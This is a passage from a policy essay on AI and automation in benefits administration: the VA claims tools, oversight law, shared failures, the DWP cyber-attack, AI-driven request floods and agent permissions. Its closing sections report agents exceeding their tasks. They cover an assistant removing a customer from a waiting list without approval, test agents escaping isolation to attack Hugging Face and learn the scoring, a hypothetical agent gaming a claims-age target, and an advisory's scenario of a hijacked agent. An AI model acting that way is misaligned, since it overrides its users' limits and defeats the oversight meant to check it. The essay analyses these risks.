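Defenders of review can reply that it is worth having even if the reviewer misses most errors. A clerk who stops a third of wrongful refusals has helped many people, and only a person can hear a tenant explain that her grandson moved out last week. Under Green's alternative, agencies may also keep a slow and inaccurate process for years if they must prove that each system is safe while the existing process needs no such proof. Pahlka's account of how safeguards become rigid suggests that the proof could soon become another form that nobody reads.

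Both sides could accept a test in which an agency mixes 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into the ordinary workload and counts how many its staff correct before any take effect. Airports test their security screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The agency would have a good answer to Green if staff corrected 85 of the 100, but it should stop describing the process as human review if they corrected only 20.

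### What VA's claims tool does

A veteran's disability claim can come with thousands of pages of medical and service records. VA's Automated Decision Support, part of a $485 million contract with IBM, searches the file and federal records for relevant evidence and compiles a summary sheet. A VA official then decides how disabled the veteran is, which determines how much VA pays. Paul Shute, who used to run benefits automation at VA, told the military news organisation The War Horse that gathering and digesting evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending.

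VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) dates the project to December 2021, when it covered only requests for a higher rating for high blood pressure. VA then extended it to illnesses VA presumes military service caused, such as cancers from toxic exposure. By spring 2026 it covered more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes.

The tool recommends no rating, but it largely determines what the rater sees first. The 2023 review found that the tool had missed relevant records, counted duplicates and picked out false evidence. A rater can catch false evidence by opening the document the sheet refers to. Missing evidence is much harder to catch, because finding it means reading the file, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

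VA listed a program called Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would have proposed a rating for an official to approve, but told The War Horse that it had paused the work indefinitely. It still plans to extend AI to other parts of benefits processing, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

### What staff and the department say

Jason Anderson, a rater who left VA in May 2025, called the tool "really hit or miss". It let him handle more claims, but he often had to find what it had overlooked. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said in July that VA employees were still getting incorrect information from claims technology. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told NOTUS that staff under pressure have an incentive to click "approve" because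 the AI found no problem. Debus earns his living from disputed claims, which may bias his view, but he also sees many of them.

In November, The Beam, the investigative newsroom of Arizona State University's Howard Center, published *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). In it, VA employees said an automated tool's mistakes can introduce errors into claims, delay benefits or lead to wrongful denials.

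VA responds that people make the decisions, that accuracy is improving, and that it has made multiple improvements to the tool since 2023. The watchdog signed off on its progress in December 2025. Anderson had left by then, so his experience may be out of date, but Budzinski's remarks and The Beam's investigation came later.

Published figures support each side on something:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
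|---|---|---|
| Claims backlog (over 125 days old) | More than 400,000 in March 2024 | About 70,000 in 2026 |
| Claims with no error, by VA's count | About 79% at the low point in 2024 | About 83% in 2026 |
| Medical issues decided correctly, by VA's count | About 97% in spring 2022, then 90% at the end of the Biden administration | About 94% in spring 2026 |
| Claims denied | 35% in the 2024 financial year | 39% in October to December 2025 |
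| Requests for a second review still pending | Level in January 2025 | About twice that level in 2026 |

The two accuracy measures differ because one claim can raise several medical issues. If VA gets each issue right 94% of the time and a claim has three, the chance of getting all three right is about 83% (0.94^3).

The number of errors can also rise while accuracy improves. For example, a hypothetical agency that completes two million claims with errors in 21% of them gets 420,000 wrong. If it then completes three million with errors in 17%, it gets 510,000 wrong. A lawyer would see many more mistakes, even though the agency could truthfully report progress. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, has similarly said that the number of appeals has risen while the appeal rate has stayed at about 11%.

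VA's count is still open to doubt. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits at the inspector general's office, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist. She said her office looks for any departure from law or policy and finds a higher error rate. If VA's checklist has stayed the same, its figures could still correctly show whether the error rate is rising or falling.

VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims in late 2025 than in the same months two years earlier, but granted 9,000 fewer. This rise in denials also has several possible explanations. For example, the claims may have been weaker, or hurried staff may have found it quicker to deny them.

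### Whether automation caused the errors

VA's accuracy fell most between 2022 and early 2025. Automation was spreading then, but VA's workload and staff were also growing. The PACT Act of 2022 made millions more veterans eligible for benefits because of toxic exposures, and VA hired thousands of people to handle the claims (more than 10,000 between 2021 and 2024, according to The War Horse). Inexperienced staff applying new rules would have made more mistakes with or without the tool.

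From 2025, VA lost about 2,400 claims processors, raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month and relied more on automation. Accuracy, by VA's own count, rose in this period. If the tool had been the main cause of the earlier fall, accuracy would probably have kept falling as its use spread. The rise is only weak evidence that the tool was not the main cause, because the new staff were also gaining experience, which could have hidden any harm the tool did.

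Automation would most plausibly do damage by leading managers to set higher targets. A good summary sheet saves time, and a manager can let raters spend that time reading the file or give them more claims. VA seems to have mostly given them more claims. A rater who once had an hour and no summary may now have half an hour and a summary that sometimes omits things. Both the tool and the target would then contribute to errors, so improving only the tool would not be enough.

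The claim that automation caused a surge in errors at VA is plausible but unproven, and VA could test it more thoroughly than anyone has so far. The tool was introduced for different medical conditions at different times, so analysts could compare how error rates changed for each condition after its introduction with how they changed for conditions it did not yet cover. They could also check a few hundred wrong denials to see whether the summary sheet left out the decisive document.

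The appeals board, which should catch raters' errors, is under similar pressure. Its most experienced lawyers must now draft four decisions a week instead of three. In a survey commissioned by their union, 97% said the new quotas made errors more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review. The union is fighting the quotas, so it has an interest in those answers. Still, if the rater and the appeal lawyer are both skimming, they will tend to miss errors in the same long and complicated files.

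### Claims that no official decided

In July 2026 Robert Orifici, a VA technology official, told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop. Devlin had gone further, saying that automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*). These assurances are not true of some benefits VA pays to survivors.

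When a veteran dies of a condition linked to military service, the family can claim a monthly payment. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes software that can approve these claims without human involvement. The software reads the death certificate and application, applies fixed rules and writes the approval letter. It passes claims it cannot approve to a person.

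Of about 8,100 approvals in a year, at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect, though most of the families were entitled to the money. Some defects were minor, such as an internal sheet listing items in the wrong order. About 190 decisions led to wrong payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. More seriously, at least 7,000 families did not receive a statement of the findings in their favour. Such findings generally bind VA in later decisions, so a widow who does not know about them could find it harder to defend her claim.

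An analyst noticed part of the problem in April 2020, about when the automation began, and reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and VA OIG found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. VA's quality checklist could not have caught them, because for automated claims it mainly covered whether the software had worked as designed. VA OIG warns that the errors will recur until VA fixes the rules behind them, because the software applies the same rules every time.

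Errors in burial claims contradict Devlin's assurance more directly. MeriTalk reports a watchdog's estimate that 83% of 12,500 automated burial claims in a period ending in March 2024 contained an error. Most of the errors involved the cost of transporting the body. The software denied some of those claims when it should have passed them to an official, and about 2,000 claims were underpaid.

VA OIG (2026) estimated that human claims processors made errors in about 34% of cases where VA considered reducing a veteran's compensation. This suggests that sending every claim back to a person would also produce many errors. It does not show that software is more accurate, because those cases are probably harder than a straightforward death claim.

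In the PACT Act, Congress told VA to plan its technology on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to approve claims. The plan VA sent to Congress did not mention that some death claims were processed without human involvement.

### What American agencies must check

The main American rule for civilian agencies is M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

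These duties apply only if a system counts as high-impact, and the test for that has become narrower. Brookings describes the Biden administration's test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Now the AI's output must be "the principal basis" for the outcome. If a fraud score determines which 1,000 of 50,000 claimants an officer investigates, it significantly influences what happens to those people, but the agency can argue that the officer's findings are the principal basis for any penalty.

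The change has had some effect, though less than its wording might suggest. Agencies flagged 445 uses as high-risk in 2025, up from 351 in 2024, but the flagged share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Among the uses that Brookings could match across both years, 175 kept the label, 32 lost it and eight gained it. Nine of the 32 that lost it were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

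The narrower test also gives agencies an incentive to name an official who formally decides. An agency that does so can argue that its system is not high-impact, and so avoid the duties that would show whether the official can really check the system. For example, if VA's summary sheet omits a record and the rater never sees it, the rater cannot rely on it, yet VA can still say that the rater's judgement was the basis for the decision.

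Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 were missing some of the required information about managing risk. Missing information does not prove that nobody tested a system, and the memo gave agencies until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. But outsiders have little other evidence, so Congress cannot tell whether an agency tested its software without reporting it or never tested it at all.

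### European and British law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is stricter on paper. It treats AI as high-risk if public bodies use it to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The people who oversee such a system must understand its limits, be aware of automation bias and be able to disregard its output or stop the system. The public body must give them the training and authority they need, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

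This nearly matches the list of what a reviewer needs, but the Act sets no minimum time per case. The Act also has two large gaps. It does not count software that only follows human-written rules as AI, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or VA's system for death claims. It also exempts AI that does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the AI profiles people, and an agency might try to describe a document-summarising tool that way.

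The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone them until as late as December 2027 for this group of systems. Under the 2024 text, authorities have until August 2030 to bring systems they already use into compliance. Many of the systems that handle European benefit claims in 2029 may therefore not have to comply yet.

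European data-protection law already covers some of the gap by restricting decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing, whether or not the software counts as AI. In the 2023 SCHUFA case on credit scores, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Under similar reasoning, a benefits decision signed by an official could still count as automated if the official relied heavily on the software's output.

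Britain kept the same restriction after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These rules apply unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, which should exclude someone approving a case every few seconds. What counts as meaningful will depend on guidance and court cases. The safeguards depend heavily on claimants realising that a decision is wrong and complaining.

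### Records and responsibility

An agency can establish whether human involvement was meaningful only if it kept the right records. After complaints about the fast official in Philadelphia, two teams inside VA analysed how many claims the official had approved, but neither established which documents the official had opened. Knowing this would have been better evidence than the total, because an official who never opened a medical report cannot have checked it.

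The file for an AI-assisted decision should contain what the system showed the official, which version of the system produced it and which documents it drew on. It should also record what the official opened, how long they spent and what they changed. GAO warns that AI's lack of transparency could make errors in veterans' claims harder to detect, and these records would help people detect them even when nobody can explain the model. The use of these records needs limits, because reviews will get worse if managers use them to punish officials who take longer than average.

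Good records also help assign responsibility correctly, because a signature identifies only the official who signed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. An official who had 2.4 minutes and a misleading summary is in that position. The official should answer for ignoring a document on the screen, but the manager should answer for the time allowed, and whoever approved the system should answer for an error it repeats in thousands of cases.

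### Effects beyond the single decision

Rights to challenge a decision, such as appeal or human intervention, apply to one case at a time. Some rules cover a system as a whole. American agencies must monitor high-impact systems and assess their effects, and the EU's fundamental-rights assessment must identify the groups a system is likely to harm. In Britain, the public sector equality duty requires authorities to consider how their policies affect people by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics. An agency that made these checks honestly should notice if its software refused far too many claims from disabled tenants.

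None of these rules clearly requires anyone to assess several systems together. Within one office, separate tools may extract the documents, summarise them, rank the claim and draft the letter. Each can count as a minor aid rather than the principal basis for a decision, even though together they leave the official very little to decide.

The same gap exists between agencies. Suppose three of them each run a fraud check that wrongly flags 5% of honest people. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest person who deals with all three gets at least one false accusation is:

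1 − 0.95^3 = about 14%

Each agency would report a rate of 5%. If the checks use similar data, fewer people are falsely accused, but some are accused by all three agencies at once and may lose their help with rent, their disability benefit and their tax refund in the same month. To find those people, an auditor would need to match records across all three agencies, and the privacy laws that protect claimants could make that difficult.

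## Whether a single failure can spread across government

Offices that share a model, a supplier or a database can fail together, so Premise 5, that a fault stays within one office, may not hold for them. The premise was more plausible when each office kept its own paper files, because a fire in one town hall did not burn the records in the next. Correlated failures are easy to overlook because the average number of errors may not rise if an agency makes slightly fewer errors in most years and far more in one.

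### A million claims and one shared fault

Suppose an agency decides N claims and gets each one wrong with probability p. The average number of errors is N × p, whether or not the errors are related. How far the total strays from that average also depends on ρ (the Greek letter rho), the correlation between errors in any two claims. If ρ is 0, finding one wrong claim gives no clue about any other. If ρ is 1, the claims are either all right or all wrong. The variance of the total is:

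variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Its square root is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a total tends to fall from its average. For one million claims and a 1% error rate:

average = 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 errors

standard deviation if ρ = 0: √9,900 = about 100

standard deviation if ρ = 0.01: √(9,900 × 10,001) = about 9,950

Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors has a large effect across a million claims, because the claims form about 500 billion pairs and the small effects in each pair add up. At that correlation, once an auditor has found one wrong claim, the chance that another is wrong rises from 1% to about 2%.

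With independent errors, the agency would make between 9,800 and 10,200 mistakes in about 95 years out of 100, and it could hire appeal staff to match. With a correlation of 0.01 it can't plan like that, because the standard deviation is almost as large as the average. Several patterns of good and bad years would produce a standard deviation of that size. One that fits these figures exactly is an agency with a 1% chance each year of a shared fault, such as a faulty update that misreads one kind of pension letter:

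| | Ordinary year | Year with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99% | 1% |
| Error rate | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| Wrong decisions | 9,000 | 109,000 |
| Appeals, if one person in five appeals | 1,800 | 21,800 |

If the agency tested its software on a sample of last year's claims, it would almost certainly find the 0.9% and miss the rest. It would correctly conclude that the software was performing slightly better than average.

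Human staff also make correlated errors, because they share manuals, training and managers. Robodebt's averaging rule would have been just as wrong if clerks had applied it by hand. But a model's errors can affect several agencies if they all use it, while a manual seldom applies to more than one.

Dividing the work among separate systems makes the total number of errors less variable. If ten separately built systems each handled 100,000 of the claims, and faults in one were unrelated to faults in the others, the standard deviation would fall from 9,950 to about 3,150. The average would still be 10,000 errors.

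### Shared models and suppliers

Public records show that government agencies share AI models and products a good deal, but the records aren't complete enough to measure how much. Two American departments use Google's Gemini, one to draft rules and the other to find rules to repeal, and Nevada and West Virginia bought the same SAS product for checking food-assistance cases. Most entries in the American inventory of government AI don't name a developer, so nobody could use it to work out which services would stop if a particular model stopped working.

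Two offices with the same supplier may share some faults but not others. Nevada and West Virginia may use different data and thresholds. A badly chosen threshold in one state would not affect the other, but a faulty update from the supplier could affect both. Products from different suppliers can also share faults, which is harder to spot. An agency may hire two contractors so that one can back up the other, without knowing that both built their products on the same LLM.

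Agencies can also lose a supplier without any technical fault. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Federal offices that relied on Claude had to find a substitute, though most had no part in the dispute. Claude appeared in less than 1% of the uses in the inventory, so this was a small test of how government copes with losing a supplier. An office that drafts letters with one LLM can probably switch to another fairly quickly, or go back to writing them itself. Replacing a model that reads claims and updates records would take much longer, because staff would have to test the new one on every type of case before trusting it with payments.

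The obvious remedy is to use more suppliers, but this has a cost. Suppose ten agencies each have their own supplier, and each supplier is out of action one day in 100. If the outages are independent, at least one agency is down on about 9.6% of days:

1 − 0.99^10 = about 0.096

If all ten agencies share one equally reliable supplier, failures occur on only 1% of days, but each one stops all ten agencies. The total number of lost agency-days is the same. A large supplier may also be more reliable than ten small ones, since it can afford better security staff. Sharing is therefore reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but less so for services that the same household relies on, because a tenant can cope with a late tax refund more easily if her disability benefit arrives on time.

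### The attack on Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions pays the state pension and most working-age benefits in Britain, which makes it the country's largest department by spending. It detected a cyber-attack on the evening of 26 November 2026 and announced the next morning that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution (DWP, 2026).

Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists nine affected benefits: Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), the state pension, Pension Credit, Carer's Allowance, two benefits for people who are unemployed or too ill to work, and three disability benefits. The attack also affected Tell Us Once, which lets a bereaved family report a death to several parts of government at once. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reports that about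 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not reach the online journals they use to deal with the department.

Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* records that Universal Credit's online service returned on 2 December, six days after the attack, while the services for pensions and Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) were still offline. Peters (2026) reported the following day, in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, that access might be intermittent at first.

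Most payments continued. The department said that it would keep making its roughly 2.5 million daily payments, presumably because the payment system could run without the websites. Some claimants nevertheless reported missed or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). When a member of parliament asked how many payments had been missed each day, the department gave no number and repeated that regular payments were unaffected, according to the reply published by UK Parliament. Asked about the cost, the department told UK Parliament that it had not estimated it.

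Staff took over some of the work by hand. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month so that the department can work out their payments. A minister explained in a written answer (UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026) that claimants had reported their income at a jobcentre or by phone to a case manager. The department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines and promised not to penalise anyone for missing a task because of the attack.

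New claimants had less protection than people already receiving benefits, whose payments all arrived on time. People can ask the department to backdate most benefits to the day they first tried to claim, but not Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance. A disabled person who spent several days trying to claim one of these could therefore lose money. People could still claim all three by phone, and Citizens Advice told callers who couldn't get through to write down when they had rung and how long they had waited.

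### What AI had to do with it

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. Downing Street was more cautious that day, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested it was AI-enabled. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or had carried out the attack as an agent (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment.

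Speed alone is weak evidence, since hackers have used ordinary automated scripts for decades. Investigators may have better evidence that they have not published. The wider trend makes the claim plausible. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports Burnham's statement that the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence, had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre stressed that these attacks were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, so ordinary precautions such as prompt software updates should still stop many of them.

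The British government has not been good at ordinary precautions. In January 2026 it admitted that it could not meet its target of protecting all government organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030. After the attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's defences. The department has found no evidence that anyone took personal data, although some of the affected systems held it.

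In all these accounts the attackers used AI, and ministers have not blamed any AI that the department itself uses. The attack is therefore evidence about dependence on central systems rather than a failure of administrative AI. It still counts against premise 5, because one incident interrupted services for pensioners, carers, disabled people and the unemployed, whose benefits have separate rules and often separate staff. Administrative AI could increase this dependence if agencies connect more databases so that an agent can work across them, because an intruder who took over the agent's account could then reach all of them.

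### When recovery takes months

Six days is short by recent British standards. Attackers breached the online portal of the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who cannot afford one, on New Year's Eve 2024. The agency discovered the intrusion in April 2025 and shut many digital services from May, according to Solicitor News' *Legal aid systems restored after cyberattack as ministers push faster reform*. By then, criminals had accessed sensitive personal details. In January 2026, a minister told Parliament that the agency had restored its systems for criminal-case applications and most criminal billing (UK Parliament, 2026), so some services had been down for about eight months. Emergency arrangements kept lawyers paid and legal aid available.

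The London borough of Kensington and Chelsea took all its systems offline after a cyber attack in December 2025. The council's *Nearly all Council services restored following cyber attack* (2026) reported on 1 July that 94% of the systems were working again. The council expected to restore the rest by the end of the summer and was still clearing backlogs.

Neither outage spread to the rest of government or came close to a catastrophe. But they show that a public body can lose its computers for most of a year, which would matter more for a national benefits department than for one borough.

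### Overload

A service can also fail because too many people use it at once, even without a fault or an attack. AI makes this more likely by helping people write to government. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, because most can now search the web and use other tools.

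The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, using LLMs to find and code candidate cases and people to check them. A case qualified if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified. In 58 of these, officials attributed the change to AI.

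Requests to government became more complex in 90% of the cases studied and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. In 87% of cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that AI had made easy to produce. People still handled the rest of the process themselves, and the researchers found no clear evidence yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own. German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to claim disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and in the United States, organised groups filed mass challenges to voter registrations.

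The 84 cases do not prove that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues do not claim they do. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method favours cases where officials can recognise AI use. A clerk will notice an oddly polished 40-page complaint but cannot tell whether AI filled in a short web form. The study probably also missed some cases because it required a public statement about AI.

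Even a moderate surge can do lasting damage to a service that is already busy. For example, a hypothetical court might be able to decide 1,000 cases a month and receive 950. If cases rose by 55%, it would receive about 1,470 a month and leave 470 of them undecided. After a year, the backlog would be nearly 5,700 cases, or almost six months' work.

The study sets out a matrix of 13 factors for judging which services are most exposed. Some affect how likely a flood is, such as how capable and accessible AI agents are, how easily they can use the service, how much effort an application used to take, and how much the applicant stands to gain. The others affect how much harm a flood would do, such as how much spare capacity the service has, whether the law requires a response to every request, and whether the budget assumes that many eligible people will never apply.

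An appeal against a refused benefit scores badly on most of these. It is written in free text, it used to take skill to write, it can be worth thousands of pounds, and a tribunal must answer it. An annual tax return is less exposed in one respect, because each person can file only one. Checking online whether a car is taxed carries hardly any risk, because no official has to read anything.

Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases, usually in small ways. The study groups the possible responses as follows:

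| Response | Examples | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make applying harder | Fees, limits per person, appointments in person | Fast, even during a surge | Deters poorer and less confident people most |
| Make applying less worthwhile | Lower payments, narrower eligibility, fines for failed applications | Usually needs legislation | Can conflict with aims such as reducing poverty |
| Redesign the service | Structured forms, identity checks, payment without an application | Often years | High initial cost and cooperation between agencies |
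| Process requests with AI | Sorting, correspondence, deciding routine cases | Needs preparation | Legal limits and dependence on a supplier |

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that flooding does not pose a severe operational risk, because governments can nearly always make applying harder. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Measures like these protect government offices but also make it harder for people with a good reason to write to them. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments audit their most exposed services now, add digital identity checks to them, and settle which responses are legal, so that they have a better option than fees ready when a surge begins.

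That conclusion seems right for one service at a time but is less certain for several at once. Millions of people use the same few chatbots, so a new feature that files appeals automatically could affect every tribunal in a country in the same month. Digital identity would help with this, but an outage in the identity system would lock people out of every service that required it.

Flooding could also combine with a shared fault. In the bad year described earlier, 109,000 wrong decisions led to 21,800 appeals because one person in five appealed. If chatbots made appealing so easy that half did, the tribunal would receive 54,500 appeals. Everyone appealing would have to wait, although most of their appeals would be justified and they would be better off than Robodebt's victims, many of whom never challenged their debts.

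### What would make an outage catastrophic

The British attack was disruptive rather than disastrous mainly because people were still paid. For an event to be much worse, payments would have to stop for months, with the records lost or unreliable and too few trained staff to take over.

Staff could not simply do the whole job by hand. Suppose the payment system failed and an official needed 15 minutes to work out each Universal Credit award:

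8.4 million awards × 0.25 hours = 2.1 million hours a month

That work would take 15,000 people working full-time, at 140 hours a month each. The 600 civil servants who moved to the phones could have handled about 4% of the awards.

A cruder fallback would be much more useful at first. The department could pay everyone the same amount as last month and correct the mistakes later. This needs very few staff, but it does need a recent list of names, amounts and bank accounts, stored where an attacker cannot reach it, and a bank that can process it. The list also goes out of date. If 5% of awards should change each month, about a quarter will be wrong after six months (1 − 0.95^6), and people who have lost their jobs since the list was made will get nothing unless somebody adds them.

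Backups can restore correct records only if they were made before the records were corrupted. At the Legal Aid Agency, the intruders went unnoticed for at least three months. If intruders spent that long altering bank details undetected at a benefits agency that kept backups for 30 days, every backup would contain the altered details. The agency would also need older backups and a way to tell which changes were genuine. An AI system that misread documents for three months would cause the same problem.

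Trained staff are the hardest protection to restore, because an agency can't replace them quickly in an emergency. Some are lost to job cuts, and several American agencies made cuts before the automation that was supposed to make up for them arrived. Offices can also lose the ability to work by hand without dismissing anyone. A caseworker who joined after the software arrived may never have calculated an award by hand, and a manual that nobody uses soon goes out of date. Flooding makes this worse. Governments responded to it by introducing AI tools in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found. Once an office relies on AI to read five times as many letters as before, its original staff could not keep up if the AI stopped, even if they still had their old skills.

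An agency can test its fallback by using it. One benefits office could process new claims without its AI for a day every few months and count how many it completed correctly. The agency would then learn, before an attack, whether anyone there still knew how to do the work. The test would delay some claims, and managers with production targets would dislike it.

Even a long failure would probably not meet the definition of catastrophe used here, which requires mass death or a lasting loss of society's control over its government. Several months without benefits would cause hunger, evictions and some deaths. But a rich country could help people in other ways, such as emergency grants through councils, bank loans, and food from charities and shops, and its government would have strong political reasons to act. To cause mass death, the failure would probably have to coincide with a war or a pandemic,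 or also disable health and emergency services. Poor countries with fewer alternatives would be at greater risk.

Multiplying the separate chances that an agency's fallbacks will fail can greatly understate the chance that they all fail together. If backups, trained staff and alternative suppliers each had a one-in-ten chance of failing when an agency needed them, the chance of all three failing together would be one in 1,000 if the failures were independent. Assuming independence is a mistake here, for the reason the variance formula shows. A capable attacker would deliberately target the backups, and an agency that had cut its staff to save money may well have chosen a single supplier for the same reason. The true chance could be much closer to one in ten, so an agency should keep at least one fallback that doesn't share a network, a supplier or a budget with the system it would replace.

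## Whether AI agents given paperwork stay within their task

How far a fault or an attack can spread depends partly on what each system can do. Premise 6 is that a system cannot act beyond its task, which is true of a scoring formula. The housing-benefit equations may produce a wrong number, but they can't email it to a tenant's landlord or change the tenant's bank details, because nobody wrote code that does those things.

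An AI agent can do more than its assigned task. The LLM that summarises a tenant's letter can also write code, search databases and compose messages to other offices. If a council makes it a claims assistant, that role is only text in its instructions. The agent is limited by its permissions, which are what the surrounding software lets it do, and by its training, which makes it more likely to follow instructions and refuse improper ones. Permissions are the firmer limit. If the payment system rejects every request from the agent's account, nothing the model writes can produce a payment, whereas training only changes how likely the model is to try.

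*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a framework from Singapore's government technology agency that judges an agent by the actions it can carry out on its own. A list of the agent's tools is less informative, because one tool can allow many actions. A connection to a document store, for instance, might let an agent overwrite files as well as read them. The framework's list of actions includes editing data, running code, making payments and publishing official communications without human oversight. Under this approach, a "correspondence assistant" that saves a draft for an officer to read can need very different controls from one that posts a refusal in the council's name.

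### One claims agent with three sets of permissions

Suppose a council uses one model for housing-benefit claims and can choose how much to let it do:

| Permission | What the agent can do | Worst plausible outcome | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Search claims and answer an officer's questions | It discloses thousands of people's bank and health details | Access to one claim at a time, and no way to send data outside the office |
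| Draft a decision | Also save a proposed award or refusal | Officers approve thousands of wrong refusals | The officers' checks |
| Issue payments | Also pay, stop or redirect benefits | It stops or misdirects payments on every claim it can reach | Limits built into the payment system |

An agent with read-only access can still do harm by disclosing information, which a council can't take back, whereas it can usually correct a payment. The drafting agent's safety depends on how well officers check its drafts, and hurried officers often check badly. The harm the paying agent could do depends largely on how fast it works and how soon somebody notices a problem. An agent that wrongly changes ten claims a minute would alter 4,800 in an eight-hour day. If the average award is £110 a week, that puts £528,000 of weekly payments at risk. A limit of 200 changes a day, set in the payment system, would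 reduce this to £22,000.

Estonia is starting cautiously. Its government is upgrading a chatbot called Bürokratt so that an LLM can look up information in state databases. In the long term, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, Bürokratt is meant to coordinate the agents of different government bodies. It would then need much closer supervision, even if it were never allowed to make payments, because its requests could lead other agents to act.

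Agents' permissions also tend to grow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (Australia's cyber-intelligence agency) and five counterparts in allied countries, describes an imaginary organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts for convenience. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at the start, and other agents come to trust its output. A criminal then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

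The six agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out all three versions of the claims agent, since even the read-only one has access to bank statements. Governments that plan to use agents for casework are therefore going further than their own security advisers recommend.

### Agents that exceeded their task

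The closest example to clerical work is an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed, according to a news report that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted in August 2026. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it could not undo the removal. Security specialists call this specification gaming, meaning that a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. For instance, an AI agent told to reduce the number of benefits claims older than 60 days might ask each claimant for one more document if that reset the claim's age.

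In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

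This is poor evidence about how often a benefits agent would misbehave. The test asked the agents to hack software, many of them had impossible tasks, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, notes that the investigators were not asked how effective the safeguards were, so the findings do not show how well ordinary controls would have worked. They are more useful as a warning about isolation. A leading AI company wrongly thought it had separated its agents, and a benefits agency with less expertise could easily make the same mistake.

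### How cheating spreads between agents

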